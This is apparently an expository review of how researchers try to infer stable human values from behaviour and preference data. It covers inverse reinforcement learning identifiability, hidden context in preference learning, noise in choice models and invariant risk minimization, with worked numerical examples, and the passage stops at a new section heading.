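In the standard model of behaviour over time, a person is in some state, picks an action, receives a reward that depends on both, and moves to a new state. A discount factor makes later rewards count for less. With a factor of 0.9, a reward tomorrow counts for 90% of the same reward today. The environment determines where each action leads. The reward for each state and action depends on the person and stays the same when the environment changes, so it represents what persists across contexts.

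Suppose Anna and Ben each live in either a village or a city. Every day, they can stay or take a train to the other. Anna doesn't care where she lives or whether she travels. Ben likes being in the city, but he hates travelling there and loves travelling back to the village.

| Reward for | Anna | Ben |
|---|---|---|
| Staying in the village | 0 | 0 |
| Staying in the city | 0 | 1 |
| Boarding in the village | 0 | −9 |
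| Boarding in the city | 0 | 10 |

Anna and Ben could each decide whether to travel by tossing a coin every morning and be no worse off. For Ben, being in the city is worth 10 more than being in the village. In the city, he can collect 10 by going home or 1 a day by staying, which also adds up to 10 after discounting. If he boards in the village, he loses 9 today and gains 10 tomorrow, which is worth 9 today. He is therefore indifferent in both places, and an observer could watch him and Anna forever without telling them apart.

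Cao, Cohen and Szpruch (2021), in *Identifiability in inverse reinforcement learning*, prove that this always happens with one environment. In their model, people choose by a rule like the Bradley-Terry formula, applied to the immediate reward plus the discounted prospects of the next state. A state's prospects are the total that the person can expect from there on. The technical name for the list of these totals is the value function, although it has nothing to do with values in the sense of what a person cares about. If we pick any prospects we like, the following reward produces exactly the behaviour we observed:

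reward for an action = log(probability of the action) + prospects now − 0.9 × expected prospects next

Counting the unknowns gives the same result. With two states and two actions, the reward consists of four numbers, but behaviour provides only two, the probability of boarding in each place. In general, behaviour leaves one number per state undetermined.

The difference between Anna and Ben matters once the environment changes. Suppose the railway alters the line so that every train ends in the village, including trains that start there. Anna still boards half the time. In the village, Ben would now pay 9 to end up where he started, and by the formula he boards about once in 8,000 days. Cao and colleagues cite the economist Robert Lucas, who argued that people's decision rules change when policy changes, so a model that only reproduces past behaviour will mislead policymakers.

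### Choosing the environments

Amin and Singh (2016), in *Towards Resolving Unidentifiability in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, ask what a researcher could learn by choosing the environments. They first set aside differences between reward functions that no experiment could detect. Adding the same amount to every reward doesn't change people's choices. If people always take the best action, neither does multiplying every reward by the same positive number, as in switching from dollars to cents.

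They call the remaining ambiguity experimental, because a better experiment can remove it. In their example, someone in a maze always takes the shortest path to a spot *x*, which sometimes passes through another spot, *y*. The person may want only *x*, or may also like *y* a little. When the researcher moves the walls, the person's new route shows that *y* is attractive too. In another maze, the person goes to *y* when it is at most 4 steps away and *x* is at least 11 steps away, which roughly shows how the two rewards compare.

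If the researcher can control where every action leads, a short series of experiments can identify how much a person values each state relative to the others. The researcher first offers choices between pairs of states, many pairs at a time, to find the states the person likes best and least. For every other state, the person then chooses between staying there and a gamble between the best and worst states. The researcher adjusts the odds until the person is nearly indifferent, which shows where that state's value lies between the two. The number of experiments grows with the logarithm of the number of states, so doubling the number of states adds only a few experiments.

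Amin and Singh call such power over someone's environment unrealistic, so they also consider a researcher who can use only certain environments. They recommend that the researcher always choose the environment guaranteed to rule out the most candidate rewards next, and prove that this does nearly as well as the best possible plan. They tested the approach on simulated mazes of 100 squares, where one square had a reward of 10, five had 1 and the rest had 0. With a single maze, even the best of many attempts misjudged the reward of at least one square by more than 5.

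Even this restricted setting assumes more control over contexts than researchers usually have when they study human values. They can rearrange a maze or a questionnaire, but they don't choose most of the contexts in which people show what matters to them, such as illness, parenthood or a new job.

### Two environments and the rank condition

Cao and colleagues show that two environments are typically enough if they differ sufficiently, because a false reward has to explain behaviour in both. In the first environment, we can change the prospects of the village and the city by any amounts *v* and *c*, and adjust the rewards so that behaviour stays the same. In the second, we can do the same with amounts *v*′ and *c*′. A false reward can explain behaviour in both environments only if the two adjustments change the rewards in the same way.

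*Utilizing Prior Solutions for Reward Shaping and Composition in Entropy-Regularized Reinforcement Learning* (2022) explains the condition in terms of reward shaping, adding bonuses and penalties that leave behaviour unchanged. If shaping the original reward separately in each environment can produce the same new reward in all of them, observation cannot determine the original.

For the old and new train lines, this gives one equation for each of the four rewards. Each row below lists the coefficients of an equation whose right-hand side is 0.

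| Reward for | *v* | *c* | *v*′ | *c*′ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Staying in the village | 0.1 | 0 | −0.1 | 0 |
| Staying in the city | 0 | 0.1 | 0 | −0.1 |
| Boarding in the village | 1 | −0.9 | −0.1 | 0 |
| Boarding in the city | −0.9 | 1 | 0.9 | −1 |

The first two rows require *v* = *v*′ and *c* = *c*′. The third then requires *v* = *c*. The fourth row is ten times the second minus nine times the first, so it adds no constraint, as expected, because the train from the city goes to the village in both environments. We can still only raise all prospects equally, which adds the same constant to every reward.

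The rank of a matrix is the number of its independent rows, which is 3 here. *Identifiability and Generalizability from Multiple Experts in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Rolland, Viano and colleagues, 2022) proves that two environments determine the reward up to a constant if and only if the rank is 2|S| − 1, where |S| is the number of states. With two states, the required rank is 3. If the railway had changed nothing, the third row would be ten times the first minus nine times the second, so the rank would be 2 and the second year would not help tell Anna and Ben apart.

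Changing how patient Anna and Ben are can serve the same purpose as changing the trains. Suppose the trains still run both ways but the discount factor falls to 0.5. Arriving in the city tomorrow no longer makes up for Ben's bad journey today, so he boards less often in the village, while Anna still chooses by coin toss. Rolland and colleagues give a separate rank condition for this case, and the original train line satisfies it.

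The condition is often easy to meet in simulations. Rolland and colleagues generated 100 pairs of random environments with 18 states and 5 actions, and every pair had the required rank of 35. In practice, though, an observer has to estimate people's choice probabilities from limited data, so the results can be unreliable when the environments barely meet the condition. If the new trains looped back to the village only 1% of the time, the rank would still be 3, but estimation errors would have about a hundred times as much effect on the inferred difference between village and city.

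These theorems assume premise 1 instead of testing it, since they take the same reward to be behind the behaviour in both environments. They do provide a partial check. Four choice probabilities have to fit a reward with only three unknown numbers (ignoring the constant), so some records fit no common reward. Such a record would show that the reward had changed or that the model was wrong. But other changes in the reward would pass the check, and the observer would infer a single reward that was false in at least one of the environments. The theorems also assume that people know where the trains go and err only at random, so systematic mistakes are another barrier to identifying the reward.

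### Circumstances that people cannot influence

Rolland and colleagues also prove that observing a person in more environments, however many, cannot identify the reward they get from an exogenous variable alone. An exogenous variable is a part of the state, such as the weather, that changes independently of the person's actions and the rest of the state. Suppose Anna received an extra reward of 5 on every sunny day. She would behave as before, because neither staying nor boarding affects the weather. Watching her in both a rainy country and a dry one would not reveal the bonus, since she gets it whatever she does. In general, we can add a different constant to the reward for each kind of weather without changing any choice.

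In one of their simulations, a traveller moved on a grid of 100 squares while a wind pushed in one of four directions, which made 400 states. Adding people who faced different winds narrowed the set of possible rewards until there were four people, after which adding more made no difference. The reward was still not identifiable, but any reward that fitted the four people's behaviour also predicted the best behaviour under every other pattern of wind.

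Two environments also failed to identify the reward in an economic model of a firm that decides how much to invest while its productivity fluctuates for outside reasons. Identification required a rank of 799, and the actual rank was 552. The observer could still predict the firm's behaviour in a third environment with much larger fluctuations. Rolland and colleagues then used economic theory to assume that the reward was a weighted sum of three known quantities (sales, remaining capital and investment), and under that assumption two environments determined the reward exactly.

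People have little or no control over many of the contexts in which they make choices. A patient can choose a doctor in an emergency but usually cannot choose whether to have the emergency. Recessions, seasons and ageing also happen regardless of what a person does. Comparing choices across such contexts can still show how the contexts change a person's preferences between the available options, because any value a context adds equally to every option cancels out. This may be enough for an assistant that only has to recommend a doctor.

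Comparing the choices a person makes within different circumstances cannot show how much they care about the circumstances themselves, which is sometimes the value we want to identify. Suppose we record the same woman's purchases, friendships and work in wartime and in peacetime. None of these choices affects whether there is a war, so we can't infer from them how much she values peace. We can learn more about that if she risks arrest at a protest that might help end the war, or emigrates to avoid it, because she is then trying to change her circumstances.

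### Contexts that people choose for themselves

Pairwise preference data have a similar gap, because comparing responses to the same prompt cannot show how much an annotator likes having that prompt. These comparisons can identify differences between the responses' scores under three conditions that Kobalczyk and van der Schaar borrow from causal inference: the recorded choices are people's real choices (consistency), no unrecorded variable confounds them (unconfoundedness), and every combination has some chance of appearing (positivity).

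Positivity can't realistically hold for every possible text, so Kobalczyk and van der Schaar apply it to features instead. If a few features determine people's scores, a learner only needs to see every combination of those features. Even then, rare combinations make learning slow. Suppose answers differ in truthfulness and in how well they follow instructions, and both differences follow bell curves. The pairs that show which quality matters more are those in which the more truthful answer is worse at following instructions. If the two differences are uncorrelated, these make up half of all pairs, but with a correlation of 0.9 they make up only 14%.

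The relevant features include those of the prompt. Kobalczyk and van der Schaar's example is conciseness. People want a summary to be shorter than a story, so the best length depends on the task. To put numbers on this, suppose conciseness runs from 0 to 10, with 8 best for summaries and 3 best for stories, and an answer loses a tenth of the squared distance from the best level. Consider two answers with conciseness 4 and 7:

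| Task | Score at 4 | Score at 7 | Chance that a person picks the more concise answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Summary | −1.6 | −0.1 | 82% |
| Story | −0.1 | −1.6 | 18% |

Suppose people always prefer the more concise summary but the longer story. If half the prompts ask for summaries and half for stories, they pick the more concise answer 50% of the time. A learner that ignored the task would estimate that length doesn't matter to them, although it matters a great deal in both tasks. The learner could ignore the task if it added the same amount to both answers' scores, because that amount would cancel out in the comparison. Kobalczyk and van der Schaar think this is rarely the case.

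A designer can include the task in the data, but people often choose their own tasks. Someone testing whether a chatbot is safe will ask dangerous questions and judge the answers by their safety, while someone who wants help will ask ordinary questions and judge the answers by their usefulness. Each person's aim determines both the context and the standard, so the data contain few examples of safety testers judging ordinary answers.

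Kobalczyk and van der Schaar studied this case with a public dataset in which people judged some answers for helpfulness and others for harmlessness. They used a version with artificial labels for how people with the other aim would have judged each pair of answers. This let them vary how often the type of prompt matched the aim, from 50%, where the two are unrelated, to 100%, as in the original data. Each training set had 30,000 comparisons, and the models always received the aim as an input.

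The simplest model received the aim as an extra input. A more complex model turned each answer into a set of features, then scored those features separately for each aim. Training also penalised this model if a second network could predict the aim from the features, which discouraged it from relying on the type of prompt. The table gives accuracy on new comparisons.

| Prompt and aim match in training | Simple model, matched tests | Simple model, mismatched tests | Elaborate model, matched tests | Elaborate model, mismatched tests |
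|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 60.9% | 60.0% | 66.3% | 63.7% |
| 90% | 64.2% | 55.9% | 68.4% | 58.9% |
| 100% | 64.1% | 54.9% | 68.4% | 53.5% |

As the share of matched examples in training rose from 50% to 100%, both models improved on matched tests and got worse on mismatched ones. A developer who tested only on data like the original would therefore choose the training set that generalised worst. The elaborate model did better than the simple one at 90%, when some mismatched examples remained, but slightly worse at 100%, which suggests that its training made better use of a few informative comparisons but could not make up for having none.

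Because the labels were artificial, the results are a less certain guide to how real people would judge. The experiment was also easier than real use in one respect, since developers usually don't know each user's aim. Kobalczyk and van der Schaar suggest asking people for the reasons behind their choices and showing them pairs of answers that differ in only one feature. They leave a full treatment of learning from several datasets to future work.

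### Pooling over unrecorded circumstances

If the data don't record the circumstances of a choice, a reward model has to give each option one score for all circumstances. *Distributional Preference Learning* (Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell, 2023) uses the term "hidden context" for information that affects people's choices but never reaches the model, such as the annotator's identity or the day of the week. The paper proves that a Bradley-Terry model trained on such data ranks options by their Borda count, a voting rule that scores each option by its average chance of beating the others. The proof assumes unlimited data, pairs drawn at random and a model flexible enough to give any option any score.

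Suppose someone makes 60% of their film choices on weekdays, when they prefer comedies to dramas and dramas to documentaries. They make the other 40% at weekends, when they prefer dramas to documentaries and documentaries to comedies.

| Film | Chance of beating the other two | Average |
|---|---|---|
| Comedy | 60% against drama, 60% against documentary | 60% |
| Drama | 40% against comedy, 100% against documentary | 70% |
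| Documentary | 40% against comedy, 0% against drama | 20% |

The model ranks drama first, then comedy, then documentary, which is not this person's order on any day. It also puts drama above comedy, although the person chooses comedy in 60% of direct comparisons between the two. If the service stopped offering documentaries, comedy would rank first. Two batches of data can therefore produce different rankings because they differ in the options offered or in the mix of weekdays and weekends, even if the person's preferences on each kind of day are the same.

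Pooling also ignores how much each person has at stake. Siththaranjan and colleagues imagine a chatbot that advises students on college admissions. Most of its users are well off and would rather not read about the Pell Grant, a US grant for low-income students, so the chatbot learns to mention it less. This spares most users a small inconvenience but seriously harms the low-income minority.

A record of one person's choices in different circumstances may not show which option is better for them on average. Suppose a patient always picks the doctor they prefer. Before planned surgery, which accounts for 80% of their choices, they prefer a thorough doctor to a brief one by 1 unit. In emergencies, the other 20%, they prefer the brief doctor by 10 units. The thorough doctor wins 80% of the time, but the brief doctor is better by 1.2 units on average. If the preference in emergencies were only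 2 units, the record would be identical, but the thorough doctor would be better by 0.4 units on average. Siththaranjan and colleagues prove that, because comparisons show which option won but not by how much, no method that uses only comparisons will always rank options by their average value to people, even with unlimited data.

Pooling does no such harm if the hidden context acts like ordinary noise, shifting each option's score independently by an amount drawn from the same distribution. The learned ranking then matches the ranking by average score. Fatigue that makes a person careless about every option might come close to this, but an emergency doesn't, because it systematically favours brief doctors.

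Siththaranjan and colleagues also developed a way to detect hidden context. Their models estimate a spread of scores for each option, and the researchers use these spreads to calculate what proportion of the total variation the recorded features explain. On the same helpfulness and harmlessness data, one version of the method gave 0.89 for the helpfulness judgements, 0.77 for the harmlessness judgements and 0.53 for the combined data. Another version gave 0.63, 0.53 and 0.41. Both versions correctly gave their lowest figure to the combined data, which was missing context. But the second version's figure for harmlessness alone was the same as the first version's for the combined data, so a single figure is hard to interpret without a comparison. Developers also can't work out from a low figure what is missing.

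Recording a separate spread for each option also loses information, as Bahlous-Boldi, Ding and colleagues (2024) point out in *Pareto Optimal Learning from Preferences with Hidden Context*. Suppose films A and B are worth 10 to someone on weekdays and 0 at weekends, while film C is worth 0 on weekdays and 10 at weekends. If weekdays and weekends are equally common in the data, all three films have the same spread. But watching A and then B is worth 20 on a weekday and 0 at the weekend, whereas watching B and then C is worth 10 on any day. Detecting this difference requires knowing which scores go together. Bahlous-Boldi and colleagues therefore learn several complete reward functions, each of which fits a set of mutually compatible choices. They aim to represent different groups of people, but the same idea could separate one person's weekday preferences from their weekend preferences.

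### Noise and the scale of weights

Even when developers record every circumstance, they can't compare weights directly across contexts, because extra noise shrinks the estimates, as it did for the tired patient. Joffre Swait and Jordan Louviere, who study how people choose between products, described this problem in 1993. The noise shrinks the weights on all features by the same factor. If a patient gives a weight of 2 to a doctor's explanations and 1 to a short wait, and cares about both just as much in a second context where the standard deviation of the noise is twice as large, the estimated weights there will be about 1 and 0.5.

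| | First context | Second context |
|---|---|---|
| Estimated weights | 2 and 1 | 1 and 0.5 |
| Chance of choosing a doctor who is one unit better on both | 95% | 82% |
| Ratio of the weights | 2 | 2 |

Hess and Rose explain in *Can scale and coefficient heterogeneity be separated in random coefficients models?* that choices identify only the product of the true weights and a scale factor that shrinks as noise grows. Choices in the second context would look the same if the patient chose as carefully as before but cared half as much about everything.

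The ratios between the weights are unaffected, so a learner can still compare them, but they show only relative changes. Suppose the estimated weights on explanations and waiting went from (2, 1) to (1, 1). The patient might care half as much about explanations as before, or might care just as much about explanations, care twice as much about waiting, and choose twice as noisily.

Some researchers hoped to separate noise from preferences statistically. *The Generalized Multinomial Logit Model* describes the view that much of the apparent variety in people's weights is variety in how randomly they choose. It introduces a model that allows for both and compares it with simpler models on ten datasets. Hess and Rose reply that such a model may fit better only because it allows a wider range of patterns in the weights, so a better fit is not evidence that it has isolated the noise. They accept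 that people differ in how noisily they choose, and they think separating noise from preferences should be possible with measurements besides the choices or, with care, by linking the noise to recorded facts about the person or the setting.

Cao and colleagues' theorems about behaviour over time avoid this difficulty by assuming that the observer already knows how random people's choices are. Without that knowledge, an observer could determine the reward in one environment only up to an unknown multiple, which might differ in the next environment.

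Ratios can also change for reasons that have little to do with the value of interest. Suppose the patient gives a thorough explanation a weight of 2, each extra day of waiting a weight of −0.1 and each dollar of the fee a weight of −0.02. The patient would then wait up to 20 days or pay up to $100 for the explanation. If the patient lost their job and each dollar mattered twice as much, they would pay only up to $50 but still wait up to 20 days. A learner that measured in money would conclude that the patient now cares half as much about explanations, while one that measured in days would find no change.

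## Which contexts to compare, how many and how different

A developer must choose how to divide preference data into environments. The data can be split by task, person, year or question wording, and "invariant" means something different after each split. Comparing one person's preferences across tasks shows what that person keeps constant. Comparing people shows what a group shares, comparing years shows what lasts, and comparing wordings shows what stays the same however the question is asked.

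### Four ways to split the same records

Suppose a health service has records of how the patient and several neighbours chose doctors in two years, sometimes by picking from a list and sometimes by rating doctors one at a time. The patient values candour equally in every situation, and more than the neighbours do. Everyone wants long consultations before planned surgery and short ones in emergencies, and the records contain the same mix of these two situations for each person, year and format. The town's main employer closed between the two years, and everyone then began to care more about fees. Everyone also tends to pick the first doctor on a list, but the order of doctors doesn't affect their ratings.

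| Influence on the choice | Patient's situations | Patient and neighbours | The two years | List and ratings |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Candour | Same | Differs | Same | Same |
| Long consultation | Differs | Same | Same | Same |
| Low fee | Same | Same | Differs | Same |
| Top of the list | Same | Same | Same | Differs |

Each of the four comparisons removes a different feature and keeps the other three. A developer who required a feature to stay the same across every batch would keep none of them, not even candour, which is the best candidate for a value. Three of the four comparisons would keep the effect of list order, which is only a result of framing.

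Values last for years and guide many kinds of situation, so it makes sense to compare one person's preferences across situations and over time. Asking the same question in different ways helps to remove framing effects. Comparing different people shows whether they share a value, which is a separate question from whether it is stable, because a patient can value candour for life even if the neighbours don't. None of these four comparisons tests whether the patient endorses a preference on reflection.

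Pritish Kamath and colleagues argue in *Does Invariant Risk Minimization Capture Invariance?* that choosing which kind of invariance to look for requires knowing something about the whole range of environments a model might meet. They also worked out when a relation that holds in the training environments will hold in new ones. If environments vary according to an analytic function, roughly one whose behaviour on any short stretch determines its behaviour everywhere, then almost any two environments are enough for the exact version of IRM. If they merely vary continuously, even infinitely many environments from one part of the range may not be enough. For example, twenty years of records from a healthy person may give no evidence of how that person's priorities would change with a serious illness.

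### More contexts than spurious features

Arjovsky and colleagues gave a guarantee for IRM with linear models, but it requires the number of environments to grow in proportion to the number of parameters in the representation. They noted that two environments were often enough in their experiments and that they could not prove a similar result for nonlinear models.

In 2020 Elan Rosenfeld, Pradeep Ravikumar and Andrej Risteski found a simpler condition in *The Risks of Invariant Risk Minimization*. They studied data with two possible labels, such as which of two answers a person preferred. Some features have the same relation to the label in every environment, and others have a relation that varies. With a linear model and unlimited data, IRM finds the right predictor if there are more environments than varying features. Otherwise, in general, some predictor that uses varying features also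 passes IRM's test, and IRM selects it because it has a lower training error than the right predictor.

For example, suppose bulleted lists and flattery are both spurious features and the noise is the same throughout. The table gives the preferred answer's average lead on each feature.

| | Lists | Flattery | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|
| First batch | 2 | 1 | 3 |
| Second batch | 1 | 2 | 3 |
| Third batch | 1 | 1 | 2 |

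With only the first two batches, IRM rejects lists alone and flattery alone, because the best weight on each differs between batches. But the sum of the two features predicts choices equally well in both, so IRM accepts it as invariant. Adding the third batch rules out the sum, and no other mixture of the two passes in all three. Chatbot answers can differ in hundreds of irrelevant ways, so by this count a developer with five labelled contexts has far too few.

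Rosenfeld and colleagues proved that, for nonlinear models, extra training environments may not help unless they roughly cover the range that the model will meet. They constructed a predictor that behaves like the right one near the training data and like an ordinary model everywhere else. With 100 varying features and one reasonable setting of the theorem's free parameter, it departs from the right predictor on at most about four training cases in a million, so it satisfies the penalised objective almost perfectly. In a distant environment where the spurious relations reverse, it can be wrong about 97% of the time. The theorem shows that such predictors exist, but not that training will find one. Rosenfeld and colleagues also argue that if the training environments did cover the whole range, ordinary training would probably do just as well as penalised training.

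### When a stronger penalty makes things worse

The linear guarantee applies to IRM's original constraint. IRMv1, the practical version, checks only whether multiplying all the predictions by one number would reduce the error in some environment. Kamath and colleagues showed in 2021 that a predictor that is not invariant can pass this check, even in a problem with two yes-or-no features.

Their example simplifies the coloured digits. Shape indicates the correct label 90% of the time in every environment. Colour indicates it 80% of the time in one training environment, 75% in the other, and only 10% in the test environment. The table gives half the average squared error.

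| Method | Colour right 80% | Colour right 75% | Colour right 10% (test) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary training | 0.15 | 0.16 | 0.28 |
| Exact IRM | 0.18 | 0.18 | 0.18 |
| IRMv1 with an unlimited penalty | 0.15 | 0.17 | 0.38 |

IRMv1 does worse than ordinary training because it relies more on colour. Its predictor is slightly too confident when shape and colour agree and not confident enough when they disagree. These errors cancel out in both training environments, so no single multiplier would improve the predictions and the penalty is zero. A stronger penalty therefore leads away from the right answer here, although it led to the right answer in the earlier example with candour and praise. This does not change however many environments are added, if colour is right more than 72% of the time in each of them. When Kamath and colleagues trained neural networks on images with this pattern,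 IRMv1 performed about as badly as ordinary training rather than worse.

They also found that requiring exact invariance can make the method fail when the data vary slightly. In another version of the problem, the shape was misleading exactly 25% of the time in all three environments, and the strict method recovered the right predictor. When they changed these figures to 24.5%, 25.5% and 25.1%, with similar small changes for colour, to imitate the effect of limited samples, the strict method predicted nothing. Real preference data always contain such differences, so a developer has to decide how much variation to tolerate.

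### Benchmarks against ordinary training

According to Kamath and colleagues, the original coloured-digit experiment chose IRM's settings partly by performance in the test environment. A developer cannot do this with contexts that have not happened yet.

Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz (2020), in *In Search of Lost Domain Generalization*, argued that a method is incomplete unless it comes with a way to choose its settings. They compared nine algorithms, including IRM, on seven image datasets, training 45,900 neural networks. Ordinary training performed as well as the best existing methods when they tuned it carefully. On a dataset of photographs, paintings, cartoons and sketches, for example, it averaged 85.7% accuracy on the style left out of training, compared with 84.5% for the best published result. Some of that gain probably came from larger networks, since most earlier work on this dataset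 used smaller ones.

*Domain Generalization Under Posterior Drift* (2025) reports that researchers later saw similar patterns on WILDS, a benchmark built from naturally occurring differences. *Are We Making Progress in Multimodal Domain Generalization?* (2026) credits the original finding with turning the field's attention to rigorous evaluation. But these benchmarks only partly test IRM. Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz point out that in every dataset except the coloured digits, the environment changes what the images look like but probably not how an image relates to its label. Only the coloured digits were built around the kind of unstable relation that IRM looks for.

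### A small penalty is weak evidence

Yoshida and Slavakis (2025), in *Robust Invariant Representation Learning by Distribution Extrapolation*, prove a bound that helps explain why IRMv1 so often fails to beat ordinary training. When the total training error is at most δ, the penalty in every training environment is at most 2*L*δ, where *L* limits how quickly the slope of the error can change. This is because error cannot fall below zero, and if it were close to zero with a steep slope, a small step would take it below.

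A low training error therefore guarantees a small penalty, whatever features the model uses. If the training environments are so similar that a spurious feature works well in all of them, the IRMv1 penalty does little to exclude it. The penalty may then be small in training but large in a new environment.

For preference data, the bound matters most when a model memorises its training set. If someone picks the better doctor 88% of the time, a model that hasn't memorised their choices can't predict them perfectly, so its error stays well above zero. Large neural networks can memorise the choices, though, and would then pass the test without having learned anything invariant.

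Yoshida and Slavakis propose exaggerating the differences between environments during training, and report better results than earlier versions of IRM on four image datasets. But this can only amplify differences that already exist. If the patient's family doctors are the thorough ones in every context, exaggeration will not add an example of a thorough cardiologist.

### How different the contexts need to be

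*Is Spurious Correlation Removal Always Learnable?* (Zhou, Li and colleagues, 2026) measures how much environments differ with a separation parameter, γ. Among cases that share the same invariant features, γ is the largest gap between environments in the average value of any spurious feature. In the paper's main model, if γ is zero because the spurious features relate to the label in the same way everywhere, no amount of data can identify the invariant part.

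If the environments do differ, and an invariant part with *k* dimensions lies among *d* dimensions in total, then:

records needed per environment ∝ *k*(*d* − *k*) / (number of environments × γ²)

If 1,000 records per environment are enough when γ is 0.6, then 9,000 are needed when it is 0.2. Multiplying both sides by the number of environments cancels it from the right-hand side, so the total number of records needed depends on γ, not on the number of environments. Adding contexts that are no more varied than the existing ones only divides the same records into smaller groups.

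The number of contexts still matters because the formula assumes that the environments vary every spurious feature and every mixture of them. This assumption is needed because a large gap in one feature can leave others unexposed. Meeting it in full takes at least one more environment than there are spurious dimensions, the same number Rosenfeld and colleagues found. Zhou and colleagues note that fewer may be enough when the spurious variation has a simpler structure.

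In their simulations, raising γ from 0.1 to 0.6 increased the proportion of invariant features that the learner found from 20% to 100%. In a separate test, ten times as many records raised it from 70% to 100%. They also measured accuracy on image tasks, in whichever group of images the model handled worst:

| Task | Ordinary training, low diversity | Ordinary training, high diversity | IRM, low diversity | IRM, high diversity |
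|---|---|---|---|---|
| Coloured digits | 54% | 76% | 61% | 84% |
| Hair colour in portraits | 76% | 89% | 82% | 90% |
| Bird type | 68% | 84% | 74% | 86% |

These results are weaker evidence for comparing environments than they look. Ordinary training improved about as much as IRM on the digits and more on the other two tasks. For the portraits and birds, "high diversity" meant removing a spurious correlation that all the environments had shared, which would help almost any method. On the digits, IRM was already 7 points ahead when γ was zero and there was nothing to compare between environments, so at least some of its lead probably came from something else.

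### When the search takes too long

Even if the data determine the invariant part, a learner may not be able to find it in a reasonable time. Exhaustive search must test 4,845 sets to choose 4 features out of 20, and about 3 × 10⁴¹ sets to choose 20 out of 1,000. In simulations designed to contain many nearly invariant alternatives, Zhou and colleagues found that the best fast method needed up to 27 times as many records as exhaustive search to reach the same accuracy.

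Zhou and colleagues also prove that no fast algorithm can always find the invariant part, provided that a certain prediction problem is hard. In that problem, a few relevant features are hidden among many, and they assume that exhaustive search would succeed with a moderate amount of data but every fast algorithm fails. Computer scientists believe that some similar problems are hard, such as finding a large group of mutual acquaintances hidden in a random network, but Zhou and colleagues do not derive their assumption from that problem. For the proof, they copy the assumed problem into two or more environments and add one spurious feature whose relation to the label varies. Any fast method that found the invariant part would then also solve the original problem, which contradicts the assumption.

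Premise 4 can fail in this way even when premise 3 is true. But the added spurious feature is easy to detect, and all the difficulty comes from the assumed prediction problem. So the theorem shows that having several environments doesn't make a hard search easy, not that comparing environments is itself hard. It also concerns specially constructed worst cases. Zhou and colleagues list conditions under which fast methods work, such as when each spurious feature's correlation with the label visibly varies across environments and each invariant feature's doesn't. Nobody has shown whether human preferences are more like the worst cases or the cases where fast methods work.

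### Evidence from text

Grunenwald and colleagues inserted telltale words into texts and also varied how much the words' reliability differed between two training environments. When a word was equally reliable in both, IRM had no instability to detect and behaved like ordinary training. A small gap was often enough for IRM to start ignoring the word, and accuracy tended to rise as the gap widened.

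Grunenwald and colleagues then tested a naturally occurring correlation, between gender and profession. A model had to identify from a short biography which of two professions a person had, one mostly male and one mostly female, such as physician and nurse. The researchers resampled the biographies so that a person's gender matched the profession's majority 99% of the time in one training environment, 80% in the other and never in the test. They also made a quarter of the training labels wrong, so that the model would be more likely to use gender as a shortcut.

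| Profession pairs | Ordinary training | IRM |
|---|---|---|
| Five with similar biographies | 28.3% | 72.3% |
| Five with dissimilar biographies | 58.4% | 85.3% |
| All ten | 43.4% | 78.8% |

IRM was more accurate for every pair, but the size of the gain varied widely. For attorneys and paralegals, it raised accuracy from 8.4% to 47.1%, which is still slightly worse than guessing. For disc jockeys and paralegals, the average gain of 6.6 points was smaller than the variation between training runs.

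The results for shortcuts caused by a confounder are also inconsistent. In the main results, IRM outperforms ordinary training on these by 7 to 46 points. In a separate table, from the search for the best penalty strength, ordinary training does better in all twelve such comparisons, although the accompanying text describes IRM as consistently better. The evidence is stronger for the other two kinds of shortcut, where the two sets of results mostly agree.

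The biographies are closer to real preference data than inserted words are, but the researchers again chose how much the shortcut's strength would vary. Someone who splits preference data by country or month cannot be sure that the shortcut's strength varies at all.

### Contexts that nobody recorded

Many records have no context label, and one response is to infer the environments. *Out-of-Distribution Generalization for Total Variation Based Invariant Risk Minimization* (Wang, Lai and Zhong, 2025) describes a method called ZIN that does this using auxiliary information, such as the time of each record. One part of ZIN uses this information to search for the division of records into environments that makes the current model's penalty as large as possible. The other part adjusts the model to keep both its error and that penalty low. The two parts alternate, so the model ends up with relations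 that hold even under the division with the largest penalty the auxiliary information allows.

The choice of auxiliary information is crucial. If the method could divide records by their outcomes, it could put every case in which the patient chose the more candid doctor in one batch and the rest in another. Candour would then predict the choice correctly every time in the first batch and wrongly every time in the second. Any preference, however stable, would look situational under this kind of split.

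Sensible auxiliary information can cause a subtler problem. Suppose 70% of the patient's night visits and 10% of the day visits were emergencies, but nobody recorded which ones. With the earlier weights of 1 before planned surgery and −0.5 in an emergency, consultation length has an average weight of −0.05 at night and 0.85 by day. A method that searches for the most damaging division will find this one, and IRM will then discard consultation length. Because the method looks for whatever varies most, it can pick out a real response to circumstances as readily as a spurious feature.

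### Checks before trusting a method

A developer with preference data can begin by checking that the contexts differ in little besides the intended way. If the aim is to compare the same person's judgements across situations, each batch should contain the same people, use the same wording and come from about the same period. Grunenwald and colleagues point out that the best predictor can change when an unrecorded cause becomes more or less common, even if every causal relation stays the same. For example, if one batch has more judgements by medical experts than another, jargon may seem to matter more in that batch, although neither the experts nor the laypeople have changed.

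The next step is to measure how much the contexts differ. Zhou and colleagues recommend training an ordinary model first, calculating how strongly each of its features correlates with the label in each environment, and then finding the gap between each feature's highest and lowest correlation. The median gap was 0.12 to 0.22 in their less informative image datasets and 0.38 to 0.45 in the more informative ones. These figures are not general thresholds, but if the gaps are close to zero, records from new kinds of context will usually help more than extra records from the old ones. It also helps to look individually at the features with the largest gaps. For the patient, consultation length would be among them, and someone who knows about emergencies should review it before an algorithm removes it.

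The developer can choose the strength of the penalty by training on all contexts but one, testing on the one left out, and repeating this for each context. Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz list this as one of three ways to choose settings. Ordinary training should get the same amount of tuning, or the comparison will favour the new method. The penalty in the omitted context is also worth measuring, because Yoshida and Slavakis's result means that a small penalty on the training contexts proves little. Repeating the analysis on random subsets of the records will show whether small sampling differences change which features survive.

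The developer can run two further tests by changing the data. In the first, the developer adds a harmless marker to the options, makes it predict choices more strongly in some contexts than in others, and sees whether the method learns to ignore it. In the second, the developer shuffles the context labels at random among the records, which makes the environments statistically alike. If the method still beats ordinary training by as much as before, its advantage did not come from comparing contexts.

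## Experiments on reward models, robots and recommenders

Most experiments on invariance have used images or texts in which the researchers controlled how well a shortcut worked. Fewer have used records of preferences or behaviour. In those experiments, an environment can be a person, a kind of activity, a language or a group that an algorithm identifies. The choice of environment affects what the method removes, and so whether what remains could be anyone's values.

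### Experts who share a goal

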